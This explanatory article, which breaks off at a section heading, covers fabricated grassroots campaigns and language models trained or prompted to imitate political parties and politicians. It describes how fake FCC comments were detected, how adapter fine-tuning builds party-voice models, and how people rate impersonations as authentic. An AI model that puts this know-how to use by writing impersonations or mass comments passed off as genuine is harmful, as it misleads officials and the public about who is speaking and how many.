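# Language models that imitate political parties, and the risk of fabricated grassroots campaigns

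## What a fabricated grassroots campaign is, and what language models change

A fabricated grassroots campaign is an organised effort to make a cause look as if ordinary people had taken it up on their own. It is usually called astroturfing, after AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass. The organisers may be companies, parties or lone enthusiasts, and they may fabricate letters to a legislator, comments on a proposed regulation or posts on social media. According to *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025), the deception is in the fake crowd, and real people may well hold the opinion it expresses. The arguments in the messages need not be false, so fact-checking is little use against such campaigns.

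Until recently, people had to write the messages in a fabricated grassroots campaign. In a synthetic grassroots campaign, a language model writes the supposed supporters' messages. A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next word. The easiest way to steer its writing is persona prompting, which means telling the model in its instructions whom to imitate. Fine-tuning instead trains an existing model further on a smaller set of texts, so that it takes on their style or content. Dawkins and colleagues used at most 2,000 posts to make their models write in the style of social media. Some of those models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the files and run them. The developer can't see how downloaded copies are used, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers has a chance of noticing a customer who requests letters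 from four thousand different voters.

### Why officials count, and why the count is weak

Legislators want to know what their voters think, and mail is one of the few sources they don't have to pay for. Claire Abernathy's *Managing constituent correspondence* reports a survey of staff in 107 US House offices in 2013 and 2014. Of these offices, 95% logged every letter and email, but only 65% recorded which side the writer took. Most also circulated a regular mail report to the rest of the staff. In 49% of offices, the report listed only the "top" issues, chosen by volume, and only nine offices said they gave the split for and against. So in many offices, an issue came to anyone's attention only if enough people wrote about it, and much of what the writers said stayed in the database.

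Those figures are more than a decade old, and congressional staff now use AI to sort constituent mail (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But the volume of mail is still high. In PoliticsHome's *I use AI as an MP*, the British MP for Northampton South describes receiving more than 500 emails a week, including template emails from charities' campaigns. *The correspondence system is adrift from its purpose* (Watts, 2026) reports that British ministers and civil servants received 181,927 pieces of correspondence from MPs and peers in 2025, much of it prompted by a member of the public writing to an MP.

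US federal agencies must take public comments into account when they write rules, as Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) explains. Although officials insist that the substance of comments matters and the quantity does not, BuzzFeed News' *The New Way To Hack Democracy* reports that agencies often publish tallies, which gives lobbyists a target. In 2014 a conservative nonprofit, American Commitment, helped to gather nearly 800,000 comments against net neutrality rules and claimed a "landslide", but the Federal Communications Commission passed the rules anyway.

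A count of messages is evidence of public feeling only if each message comes from a different person who meant it, and these systems do almost nothing to ensure that. Anyone can type any name into a comment form. When the same commission reopened the question in 2017, its site was supposed to verify commenters' email addresses, but Pew Research Center's *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality* could confirm that step for only 3% of the comments. The address example@example.com appeared 7,513 times.

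### Four acts that look alike from the inbox

A citizen with an opinion can ask a chatbot to turn it into a letter. The British blog Tax Research UK (2025) printed a letter to an MP that ChatGPT had drafted from one of the blog's posts. The wording was ChatGPT's, but a real person signed it and wanted to send it, so an MP who reads such a letter learns something true about a constituent.

The blog also invited its readers to do the same, which makes the example similar to a much older practice in which an advocacy group supplies the text and real supporters approve and sign it. Scholars of regulation call this a mass comment campaign when the messages go to an agency. The Living Library's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* gives their definition, in which organisations orchestrate large numbers of identical or nearly identical comments. A form letter still comes from the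 person who signed it, though it carries less information than a personal letter because the signer may have spent ten seconds on it.

A malattributed comment differs from that practice in lacking consent, because someone files it under the name of a person who did not write or approve it. The text may be word for word the same as in an honest campaign. A critic writing in ProMarket (2021) objected that "malattributed" makes fraud sound trivial, which is a fair objection where a firm has copied names out of stolen records. The milder word is still useful, because an official can often establish the lack of consent long before anyone can establish who lied.

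Finally, the sender may not exist. Balla, Bull, Dooling and colleagues (2022), in *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments*, group invented names with borrowed ones, as comments submitted under false identities. The difference matters to an investigator, because only a real person whose name somebody has used can answer a phone call, deny the letter and complain to a prosecutor.

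People do confuse these acts, and the confusion has consequences. When Pew Research Center published its count of duplicate comments in 2017, Fight for the Future, the campaign group that published *The FCC sabotaged its own public comments process* (2017), complained that the analysis lumped legitimate advocacy together with fraud. Next TV's *FFTF, Pew Spar Over FCC Net Neutrality Docket Analysis* reports that Pew corrected two factual errors but rejected that charge. Pew's researchers had written that there is nothing inherently wrong with filing in bulk. Both sides were right that bulk filing can be legitimate, but a count of duplicates cannot show which comments came from people who had agreed. Knowing that a machine wrote the text doesn't settle the matter either, because a language model can do the writing in any of the four cases, including the entirely honest one.

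Impersonating a party or a politician is different from fabricating a grassroots campaign. A party-voice simulator is a model fine-tuned or prompted to write as a given party or its politicians would. It deceives nobody if its operator labels the output. If the operator passes the output off as genuine, readers are misled about who is speaking, and the politician can deny it. In a fabricated grassroots campaign, readers are misled about how many people are speaking, which no single person can deny. Such a campaign can still look like impersonation. In 2017, comments against net neutrality appeared under the names of Senator Jeff Merkley and Representative Ruben Gallego, both Democrats whose party supported the rules, and both men disowned the comments. Nobody had tried to imitate their voices, and their names were used along with a few million others.

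### The net neutrality docket of 2017

Those names appeared in the largest known case of this kind, which predates modern language models. Net neutrality is the principle that broadband providers should treat all internet traffic equally, without blocking it, slowing it or charging extra for faster delivery. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry in the United States, had adopted strong rules requiring this under President Obama. In the spring of 2017 its new chairman, Ajit Pai, proposed repealing them and opened a docket, the public file of comments on a proposed rule.

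The Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its 2017 proposal to repeal net neutrality rules. In May 2021, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced that her office had found nearly 18 million of them to be fake, Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press. About 8.5 million of the fake comments supported repeal and came from a campaign funded by the broadband industry. Another 9.3 million opposed it, according to the Federalist Society's account of the findings. A 19-year-old student in California submitted more than 7.7 million of those, using software that made up the names. The investigators never traced the origin of the remaining 1.6 million or so.

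| Origin of the fake comments | Position on repeal | Number | Whose names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-funded campaign | For | over 8.5 million | Real people, without their consent |
| One student in California | Against | over 7.7 million | Invented by software |
| Unknown | Against | over 1.6 million | Not established; many gave addresses outside the US |

Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T, Comcast and the main trade associations, funded the industry campaign with $4.2 million. The campaign's organisers wanted to give Pai "volume and intellectual cover", according to an internal document from the investigation quoted by Law&Crime. One executive, a former FCC chairman, wrote in an email that Pai should be able to talk about the large number of comments on his side. Nobody in that exchange seems to have expected the comments to change Pai's mind.

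Broadband for America gathered comments for the FCC through lead generators, companies that collect and sell people's contact details. It planned to get most of the comments through co-registration, in which a website offers a reward for personal information (discounted children's films, free trials of "male enhancement" products) and shows an invitation to join the campaign alongside. Real people would then have consented, though without much thought. But the lead generators made up the consent. One small advertising firm, at the end of a chain of subcontractors, claimed to have recruited more than 1.5 million people. It had copied about 1.4 million of the names from hacked records dumped online in 2016, as BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign* recounts. James's office found that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs, but it found no evidence that the broadband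 companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. The fines were against the intermediaries, and Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) covers the latest of them.

The first good clue that comments were fake came from their text. The data scientist Jeff Kao ran all 22 million comments through software that groups similar passages. More than 17 million were duplicates or close to it, but Kao judged that many of these came from legitimate mailing campaigns, as Fortune (2017) reported. Those campaigns had not tried to hide that they were using a form letter. The suspicious comments were 1.3 million that looked varied but repeated the same block of text with phrases swapped, such as "individual citizens" for "people like me".

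The timing of the comments supported the same conclusion, though less clearly. Pew's researchers found that 86,237 comments arrived in a single second on May 24, all following one pattern but no two exactly alike. But the biggest burst, 475,482 comments in one second in July, consisted almost entirely of text from a pro-neutrality campaign site. A burst is a sign that somebody filed the comments by machine, but it doesn't show whether the people named on them had agreed.

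Others asked the supposed commenters directly. The Wall Street Journal contacted 2,757 of them, and 72% said they had not posted the comment. A project at Startup Policy Lab emailed a random sample of 450,000. Among those who replied, 88% of the people listed as favouring repeal denied having sent the comment, against 4% of those listed as favouring the existing rules. Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies Show That The Vast Majority Of People Who Said* (2017) concluded that nearly all the support for the rules was real, but James's office later counted 9.3 million fake comments on that side. An email survey can reach people whose names were used without their consent, but it misses invented people because emails to them bounce. The project did notice a high bounce rate on the pro-neutrality side but attributed it to crude spam.

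The most damaging evidence came from upload records rather than the wording of the comments. The FCC had let organisations upload comments in bulk, and the records showed who had sent which ones. BuzzFeed News checked the email addresses on 1.9 million comments uploaded by a political consultancy called Media Bridge against known data breaches. It found that 94% of the comments had an email address that appeared in one particular breach, while no other large uploader had more than a 50% overlap with that breach. Spot checks found that street addresses also matched the breached data, including typing quirks. Most of the names on the remaining comments had appeared a year earlier on comments about cable boxes. Media Bridge denied any fraud and argued that a high match rate was a sign of valid data, since most Americans' details have leaked somewhere. That would explain a high overlap with breaches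 in general, but not why so many of the addresses appeared in this particular breach.

The FCC repealed the rules in December 2017 by three votes to two, along party lines, and nobody has shown that the comments changed a vote. Balla and colleagues argue that mass, falsely attributed and computer-generated comments are not a crisis for rulemaking, because they know of no widespread harm to actual rules. But according to the Benton Institute's *The FCC asked for net neutrality opinions, then rejected most of them*, the FCC made clear that it would disregard most of the comments because so many were duplicates. Real supporters who had signed form letters were therefore disregarded too.

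### What language models change

Kao could detect the 1.3 million comments because swapping phrases leaves the sentence structure unchanged. A language model can write without a fixed template. Dawkins and colleagues set out to imitate a moderately competent astroturfer and produced 505,159 posts on eleven contested topics, including Brexit and abortion. In one condition, a model turned a single human post into ten different ones with the same meaning. In another, it worked only from a short description of a topic and a stance, so its posts could express the same opinion without sharing any sentences. When 250 people tried to tell human posts from a fine-tuned model's, they were right 54% of the time, little better than chance.

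The experiment used posts on X rather than letters to a legislator, and it tested whether readers and software could recognise single posts, not whether an analyst could spot a whole campaign. Software can also group texts by meaning, so it might still pick out ten thousand letters that make the same three points in the same order. But a real movement looks like that too, since people who read the same newsletter tend to repeat its arguments. Identical opinions are therefore not good evidence of a common source, as identical wording once was.

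Counting duplicates no longer exposes a campaign whose organisers take a little care to vary the wording, and honest campaigns become harder to trace too. The study *Public Pressure* matches millions of comments to the groups behind them with methods from plagiarism detection, which depend on shared text. Those methods work less well if an advocacy group's real supporters each have a chatbot write their letter, though nobody has done anything wrong. Varied wording also used to suggest that a person had made an effort, but Watts notes that AI makes drafting correspondence almost effortless.

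Much of the 2017 evidence would still be available if a language model had written the comments. A model can write in the voice of any voter, but an organiser who wants real names still has to get them from somewhere. Breach records, upload logs and phone calls to the named senders would work just as well, however fluent the letters. But investigators would lose the similar wording that told them where to look. BuzzFeed News began by asking the FCC for the server logs behind the comments that Kao had picked out, and it eventually traced a batch containing those comments to Media Bridge. If 22 million messages were all worded differently, with no cluster among them, an investigator would first have to decide which senders to phone.

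## How a model is trained to speak like a party

To write like a party, a model needs many examples of how the party's politicians speak, and parliaments publish them. Official transcripts name every speaker, and each speaker's party is public record. Researchers were using these transcripts before modern language models existed. In 2016, Valentin Kassarnig used transcripts of floor debates in Congress to build a program that generated speeches for a chosen American party, for or against the matter under debate. In *Llama meets EU*, Chalkidis and Brandl (2024) fine-tuned an open-weight chatbot on speeches from the European Parliament. They made a separate version for each of five political groups and checked whether each version's answers to a voter questionnaire matched its group's real positions.

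*ParliaBench* (Koniaris, Tsipi and Tsanakas, 2025) documents each step of such training for British parliamentary speeches. The researchers trained five open-weight models to write speeches for any of eleven political affiliations, then scored 27,560 speeches written with and without the training.

### From transcripts to training examples

Koniaris and colleagues used the British part of ParlaMint, a collection of transcripts from parliaments across Europe. It covers both Houses from January 2015 to July 2022. Politicians change parties, so the researchers matched each speech's date to the speaker's membership history. According to their project page, they removed procedural business and speeches of fewer than 35 or more than 1,580 words. They also dropped affiliations with fewer than 1,000 speeches, too few to learn from, which cut the number of affiliations from 28 to 11. They then sorted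 the speeches into 21 topics, such as law, energy and trade.

That left 447,778 speeches by 1,901 people, or about 100 million words. Half of the speeches are under 100 words. Conservatives gave 59% of the speeches and Labour 24%, while all 1,992 Green speeches came from three people. Some of the eleven affiliations are not parties, such as the bishops who sit in the House of Lords and the crossbenchers, who are members of the Lords without a party.

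Each training example pairs a real speech with a description that gives the party, its place on the left-right spectrum, the topic, the title of the debate and the chamber. If the speech answered a question, the description can include the question too. The model predicts the speech from the description, one word at a time, and after each batch the training software adjusts the model to make the real words a little more probable. The model learns whatever tends to follow the label "Labour" and the topic "Economics", including phrases, arguments and ways of addressing the chamber, so nobody has to write down what a Labour speech about taxation should contain. One trained model can therefore write for all eleven affiliations, and the user changes the label to switch party.

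### How an adapter works

What a language model writes depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers arranged in large tables called matrices. Adjusting all of them takes a lot of memory. Koniaris and colleagues trained an adapter instead, a small set of added weights that changes while the original model stays fixed. The standard technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Where the original model uses a matrix W, the adapted model uses

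W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A

Training changes only B and A, which are long, thin matrices. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If r is 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the numbers in W. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix the same size as W, so it can be added to W. The number r, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be, and α sets its strength. Koniaris and colleagues set both to 16, so the fraction in the formula was 1.

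Such a small correction can be enough because the model already learned English and a good deal about British politics in its original training. Fine-tuning only has to change what it tends to write. The researchers used a variant called QLoRA, which saves further memory by compressing the fixed weights to four bits each. This is one reason fine-tuning has become cheap.

The finished adapter is a small file that works with a publicly available model, and making one does not require a laboratory. One developer trained an adapter called *GovernmentGPT* on House of Commons debates since 1997 to see whether a model could debate like an MP.

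### Putting a number on a party's voice

Koniaris and colleagues devised two measures of whether a generated speech suits its party. Both use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes from texts so that similar texts get similar lists. Each list can serve as the coordinates of an arrow. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two arrows match. It is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if the arrows are at right angles.

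The first measure, Party Alignment, is the cosine similarity between the generated speech and the average embedding of the party's real speeches:

Party Alignment = similarity(speech, party average)

The other measure, Political Spectrum Alignment, concerns the left-right spectrum. The researchers gave each political orientation a position from −6 (far left) through 0 (centre) to +6 (far right) and averaged the real speeches at each position. The software finds the average that is most similar to the generated speech. It then reduces the score according to the distance between that position and the one the speech was meant to have:

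Political Spectrum Alignment = similarity × max(0, 1 − distance / 12)

Suppose a speech is meant for a centrist party, at position 0, but is most similar to far-right speeches, at position 6, with a similarity of 0.62. (The example is invented, because the British data include no far-right party.) The distance is 6, so the second factor is 1 − 6/12, or 0.5, and the score is 0.62 × 0.5, or 0.31. If the best match had been at position 0 with the same similarity, the score would have been 0.62.

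Both measures are cruder than their names suggest. Party Alignment compares a speech only with the party it is supposed to imitate. A bland speech in parliamentary language might be equally close to the Labour and Conservative averages, and would then score equally well for either party. Koniaris and colleagues found that average scores differ between parties by more than chance would explain, but that doesn't show that a typical Labour speech from the model is closer to Labour than to the Conservatives.

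Embeddings also reflect a text's topic. For the trained models, average Party Alignment ranged from 0.516 on science to 0.610 on economics, a wider gap than the one between the easiest and hardest parties. Political Spectrum Alignment is lenient too. If the 13 positions are evenly spaced, centre-left and centre-right are four steps apart, so a Labour speech that sounded Conservative would lose only a third of its score.

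The researchers added twelve other measures. Six are automatic tests of qualities such as fluency and variety. The other six are grades from 1 to 10 from Flow-Judge, a small language model built to evaluate text. One grade is for authenticity, meaning how much a speech sounds like a Westminster politician rather than a machine.

### What the training gained and lost

Koniaris and colleagues gave the same descriptions to each of the five models with and without its adapter. Software rejected speeches that were garbled, off topic or too short, and the model tried again up to three times. The researchers kept only the descriptions for which all ten versions succeeded. The versions without adapters failed more often, so this rule probably made them look better by removing many of their worst cases.

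The table shows average scores before and after training, as Koniaris and colleagues give them on their demonstration page.

| Model | Party Alignment (0 to 1) | Political Spectrum Alignment (0 to 1) | Judged authenticity (1 to 10) | Judged overall quality (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.504 → 0.576 | 0.399 → 0.487 | 4.40 → 6.11 | 4.79 → 5.40 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.543 → 0.590 | 0.444 → 0.498 | 3.84 → 4.21 | 4.44 → 4.95 |
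| Mistral 7B | 0.521 → 0.507 | 0.418 → 0.437 | 4.24 → 3.98 | 4.18 → 3.73 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.560 → 0.572 | 0.444 → 0.488 | 6.57 → 5.73 | 6.35 → 5.01 |
| Yi 6B | 0.423 → 0.582 | 0.343 → 0.493 | 2.98 → 6.10 | 3.08 → 5.39 |

Political Spectrum Alignment rose for all five models, and Party Alignment for all but Mistral. Yi had the lowest scores before training and gained the most. Llama improved on every measure in the table. Qwen moved closer to the parties' averages, but the judge rated its speeches less authentic and considerably lower in quality. Mistral's speeches became much more concise and lost a little in authenticity and quality. Across the fourteen measures and five models, 45 of 70 comparisons showed a statistically significant improvement.

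As a side effect, training made the speeches from four of the five models more similar in wording, though their similarity had been very low before training. In the version of the paper published in May 2026, Koniaris and colleagues describe a trade-off between political authenticity and lexical diversity, which could matter to anyone trying to detect such text.

Some of the improvement probably has little to do with politics. The untrained models were base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. One speech from the untrained Yi model ends with a note that an AI assistant generated it. A model that learns to output only the speech will score better even if it learns nothing about parties. Comparing the adapters with the chat versions of the same models would have been a harder test.

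Koniaris and colleagues acknowledge that no human rated any of these speeches, and they list human evaluation as future work. They support their method by citing research in which a language model's judgments agreed with people's more than 80% of the time, but that research involved other tasks and a much larger judge. There is also some reason to distrust this judge, because the speech it scored highest among untrained Qwen's contains statements no MP would make in the chamber. The speech, written for a Conservative on right-wing extremism, opens with a statement that it is an example of how to write such a speech and ends with an explanation of how well it reflects the party's position.

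The scores also don't measure whether a speech is true. A speech on nuclear weapons by a trained Mistral model describes 2018 as the 70th anniversary of both the atomic bombing of Japan, which was in 1945, and the founding of NATO, which was in 1949. Training an adapter makes a model more likely to write what a party's politicians typically say, including mentions of anniversaries, but it doesn't check the dates.

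### Why some parties are harder to imitate

A small party gives the model less to learn from, and its few speakers may not be typical. The data has only three Green speakers, so a model can hardly separate the party's way of speaking from their individual habits. But among the trained models, the bishops, the smallest group, had the highest average Party Alignment (0.602), and the Conservatives, the largest, had the second lowest (0.551). Koniaris and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in difficulty between parties.

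Small groups gave less consistent results. For members of Parliament listed as non-affiliated, Party Alignment ranged from 0.436 with Mistral to 0.633 with Yi. These members have little in common besides belonging to no party, so there may be no shared way of speaking for a model to learn. Bishops presumably sound more like one another. The Conservative average, by contrast, combines 792 speakers on every subject of government, so any single speech may differ noticeably from it.

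Chalkidis and Brandl reached a similar conclusion with a better test, because they compared their models' opinions with the parties' stated positions on 22 questions. The centre-right European People's Party supplied 25,455 speeches, more than any other group, but the model trained on them clearly deviated from the party's positions. The models for the Greens and for Identity and Democracy, a far-right group, matched their groups' positions well with fewer than 7,000 speeches each. Chalkidis and Brandl suggest that the People's Party is a "big tent" whose members disagree, so more speeches don't make its position clearer.

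Another difficulty comes from what a model learned before fine-tuning. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, June 2026) measures how much probability ten models assign to texts that parties wrote. A text has high perplexity if the model gives low probability to the words that actually come next. For manifestos in ten languages, Lerner and Yvon ranked five families of parties on a closely related measure, giving 4 points to the family modelled best and 0 to the worst. A model that treated all parties equally would average 2 points for each. Nationalist and radical-right parties averaged between 0.4 and 0.8, so they came last in most languages. Social democrats averaged 3.0 or more.

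The pattern was much the same for models with 4 billion and 70 billion weights, and for raw models and their chat versions. Lerner and Yvon conclude that it comes from the original training and that later instruction training hardly changes it. In European Parliament speeches from 2009 to 2011, the large centre-left and centre-right groups did best, while the greens, liberals and radical left did worse. Europe of Freedom and Democracy, a Eurosceptic group, did nearly as well as the two large ones, so the bias does not simply run from left to right.

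Lerner and Yvon found that parties whose text had high perplexity also tended to get worse machine translations. They did not test imitation, but it may well suffer in the same way. If a user merely asks a model to write as a nationalist party would, the model has to produce text to which it normally assigns a low probability. Fine-tuning on the party's own speeches should help, because it directly raises the probability of such text.

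### Adding preferences and a manifesto

Imitating a party in an argument is harder than writing one speech for it, because the model has to keep to the party's position when others push back. Chatbot developers train their models to be agreeable and neutral, which is the opposite of what a party negotiator should be. Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel tried to overcome this in *Digital Pantheon* (July 2026) for parties in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. Like Koniaris and colleagues, they used adapters, but they trained them on manifestos and added two steps.

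The researchers first split each party's 2019 manifesto into passages. For every policy in a passage, a language model wrote a question that a citizen might ask and two answers. The preferred answer stated the party's policy in the first person. The rejected answer argued from an opposing ideology or avoided taking a position. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3, a model with 27 billion weights, on the preferred answers, so that it wrote "we will" where it would otherwise have written "the party proposes".

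Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the preferred answers but does little to discourage neutral ones. Van Mulders and colleagues therefore added direct preference optimisation, which increases the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one and penalises the model for moving too far from its state after the first stage of training. They also added retrieval, in which a search program finds up to five relevant passages in the party's manifesto and gives them to the model before it writes each turn.

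The researchers used models to simulate three parties negotiating a coalition agreement on 22 policy areas, and ran the negotiation three times. The model playing the largest party, the N-VA, also acted as the formateur, the politician who leads coalition talks in Belgium. In early tests, an untuned model in this role had favoured the moderate parties.

Of the provisions in the resulting agreements, 57% came from a party's manifesto, either intact or weakened, and 14% combined ideas from several manifestos. The remaining 29% had no basis in any manifesto, even though the model was given one. These included a made-up target of spending 1.15% of national income on education.

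The same three parties formed a government in 2019, so Van Mulders and colleagues could compare the simulated provisions with the real coalition agreement. About 10% were in it, 36% were partly in it and 54% were not. Provisions that came from manifestos matched the real agreement more often than invented ones did. The real agreement was public long before Google trained Gemma 3, so the model may have memorized some of it. A language model did all the classifying, and the researchers haven't yet checked its labels against those of human experts. They also didn't compare their trained party models with prompted ones, so it isn't clear how much each step of the training contributed.

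### Prompting instead of training

Persona prompting does not retrain the model. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, tested how well this method predicts votes, using 27,770 individual decisions from 47 votes in 2024. The prompt described each member by name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European group, and included anonymised speeches from the debate. The model then had to vote for, vote against or abstain.

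The best model reached a weighted F1 score of 0.793. For each kind of vote, the F1 score reflects both how many of the model's predictions were right and how many of the real votes it correctly identified. The weighted score averages the results for the three kinds of vote, giving more weight to the more common ones. Because 77% of the real votes were in favour, a program that always predicted a vote in favour would have scored 0.666. Prompting did improve on that, but the gain is smaller than one might assume from 0.793 alone. In a test with a smaller model, prompts with only the member's name and national party scored 0.722, almost as high as the 0.728 for the full description.

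The models best predicted the votes of centre-left, liberal and green groups, and did worst on groups at both ends of the political spectrum. They almost never predicted an abstention. When the researchers replaced the debate speeches with invented ones that took the opposite side, simulated members from the ends of the spectrum changed their votes more often than those from the centre. Persona prompts therefore seem least reliable for parties far from the model's default positions, which is a serious weakness in a tool meant to imitate parties.

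Predicting a member's vote correctly also doesn't show that a model can write like that member. *Point of Order* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning for imitating how individual judges, school board members and local councillors speak, but did not study parties. All the models got detailed prompts with a profile of the speaker and sample remarks, and some also got adapters trained on transcripts of real meetings. For each speaker, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish that person's remarks from everyone else's, then used it on the generated remarks. With prompts alone, between 26% and 38% of the remarks were classified as the intended speaker's, depending on the model. With adapters, the share was between 53% and 61%.

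But in the same comparison, the fine-tuned speakers' votes were less consistent with the positions they had argued for, although these figures varied a lot. Training on transcripts may teach a model to talk like someone more readily than to stick to that person's position. That would also explain why Van Mulders and colleagues thought preference training and retrieval were necessary.

Fine-tuning does not always improve on a prompt. In *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, Krabbe and Shi (2026) trained two small models to play different personalities and found that they did no better than the same models without fine-tuning. Krabbe and Shi started from chat models, which already follow instructions, whereas Koniaris and colleagues started from raw models. This is another reason to think the gains in *ParliaBench* would shrink against a stronger baseline.

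Prompting also seems to work better in larger models. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, had eight models answer a political questionnaire under different personas, and the answers differed more between personas in the larger models. The authoritarian-left persona still failed to shift most models in the intended direction on social questions.

The evidence for imitating a party's wording is stronger for fine-tuning than for prompting, but a prompt may be enough to reproduce the predictable positions of a mainstream party. None of these experiments tested how well the strongest commercial models imitate parties. If the trend with model size continues, those models will need less fine-tuning.

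### What the builders allow

These models have legitimate uses. Chalkidis and Brandl want to help political scientists study parties, and perhaps to inform citizens about them. Van Mulders and colleagues suggest using their simulation to explore which parties could govern together before real talks begin. Merrill and Srivastava suggest testing how a council's deliberations would change under a different agenda or different rules. A teacher could use a party-voice simulator as students' opponent in a practice debate.

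Koniaris and colleagues intend their models for research and education, as an aid to human experts, and not for use in real democratic processes. They also write that users must clearly label the speeches as AI-generated and not present them as the words of actual parliamentarians. But they released the data and models under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse them, even commercially, if they give credit. Chalkidis and Brandl chose a stricter licence that allows only non-commercial research.

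Kreutner and colleagues oppose using their simulation for actual political decisions, and they warn that prompted models could impersonate real politicians. They saw how this might work when models asked to reason before voting sometimes produced plausible arguments that used real details from a politician's life to support a position the politician had not taken.

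## Whether people take the imitation for the real politician

No human rated the speeches in *ParliaBench*, so its scores can't show whether people would take them for a real politician's words. The first large test of this used prompting instead of fine-tuning. In June 2024, a German research team showed 948 British adults real answers from a television debate and imitations written by a language model. *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2024) reported that people rated the imitations as more authentic than the real answers.

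### The *Question Time* experiment

On *Question Time*, a BBC debate programme, audience members question a panel of politicians and other public figures. Herbold and colleagues collected 520 answers by 112 panellists from 30 episodes. They had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, answer the same questions as each panellist would, in about 200 words and a conversational tone. The only information they gave it about a panellist was the first paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article, which summarises their career and any party they belong to. They did not fine-tune the model, and the only material they gave it from the programme was the questions, although 404 Media's *Scientists Asked AI to Impersonate 112 Public Figures* describes it as trained on *Question Time*.

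The participants were a representative sample of British adults who learned only at the end of the survey that a machine had written some of the answers. The researchers divided them at random into three groups. The first group saw a question, the panellist's name and a single answer, and rated how authentic, coherent and relevant the answer was. The second saw the real answer and the imitation side by side and compared them on the same qualities. The third saw a single answer with the panellist's Wikipedia paragraph and rated how far they agreed that the answer came from that person.

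As a control, the researchers showed some people in the last group a real answer under the wrong panellist's name, picked at random. If people simply believe whatever a survey attributes to a public figure, these answers should have seemed as authentic as the rest.

The 2024 paper gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two average ratings divided by their standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A revised version, *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *PLOS One* in July 2026 and uses the rank-biserial correlation r instead. This measure ranks the differences between paired ratings by size, then subtracts the share of the ranks that favours one side from the share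 that favours the other, so an r of 0.28 means the ranks split 64% to 36%. Both versions analyse the same survey, so the second is not a replication of the first.

| Comparison (the side named first did better) | Cohen's d (2024) | r (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity: imitation over real answer, one answer shown | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Authenticity: imitation over real answer, side by side | 0.22 | 0.28 |
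| Authenticity: imitation over real answer, one answer shown with biography | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Coherence: imitation over real answer, one answer shown | 1.25 | 0.84 |
| Coherence: imitation over real answer, side by side | 1.04 | 0.87 |
| Relevance: imitation over real answer, one answer shown | 1.23 | 0.82 |
| Relevance: imitation over real answer, side by side | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Authenticity: real answer with right speaker over real answer with wrong speaker | 0.46 | 0.39 |
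| Authenticity: imitation over real answer with wrong speaker | 0.71 | 0.59 |

The d of 0.66 for authenticity, from people who saw one answer without a biography, probably overstates how much more readily they believed the imitations. They rated whether the answer "is authentic", which can mean sincere as well as genuine. They also rated its coherence and relevance, so they could easily have rated a well-organised answer as more authentic for that reason. The d was only 0.28 in the group with biographies, who rated a clearer statement, that the answer came from the speaker, and did not rate coherence or relevance. The biography may also have made a difference, although one might have expected it to make the imitations more convincing, since the model had worked from the same biography.

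Even an effect of 0 would have been bad, because it would have meant that people found a real answer no more authentic than an imitation based on one paragraph of Wikipedia.

The control shows that participants had some idea of who would say what, because they rated a real answer as less authentic when it carried the wrong name. But they were about equally confident in their ratings of real, imitated and misattributed answers.

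The survey can't settle whether people who know a politician well are harder to fool. Among participants who said they were familiar with the speaker, the difference between real answers and imitations was no longer statistically significant, but neither was the difference between right and wrong speakers. Herbold and colleagues note that the ratings were distributed almost exactly as before, and they attribute the loss of significance to the smaller sample.

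### Believable answers with different content

People who saw the two answers side by side also rated about half of the pairs as dissimilar in content and about a third as similar. Similarity had almost no bearing on which answer they thought more authentic (the correlation was −0.16, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one). In a statement from the University of Passau, where the team is based, co-author Annette Hautli-Janisz calls this particularly problematic because someone could use the technology to misrepresent a speaker's views.

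That is a reasonable worry, but few participants would have remembered what a panellist said on television three years earlier. They could only judge whether an answer sounded plausible for that person.

An imitated answer can also differ in content from the real one without contradicting it. For the 2026 version, Herbold and colleagues examined 50 of the 255 dissimilar pairs. In 16 pairs, both answers took the same position but presented it differently, and in five more the question did not require a position. In another 16, only one answer addressed the question, and in 14 of those the panellist had dodged it. In the remaining 13 pairs, or 26%, the two answers took different positions. If the sample is typical, about 13% of all imitations misstated the person's position.

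The model had to guess those positions and was not set up to mislead anyone. An impostor would choose the position, and Herbold and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether people still believe an imitation that pushes a particular agenda. Such an imitation might be harder to believe, since many readers would balk at a Green politician who praised coal, however fluently.

### Prepared text against live speech

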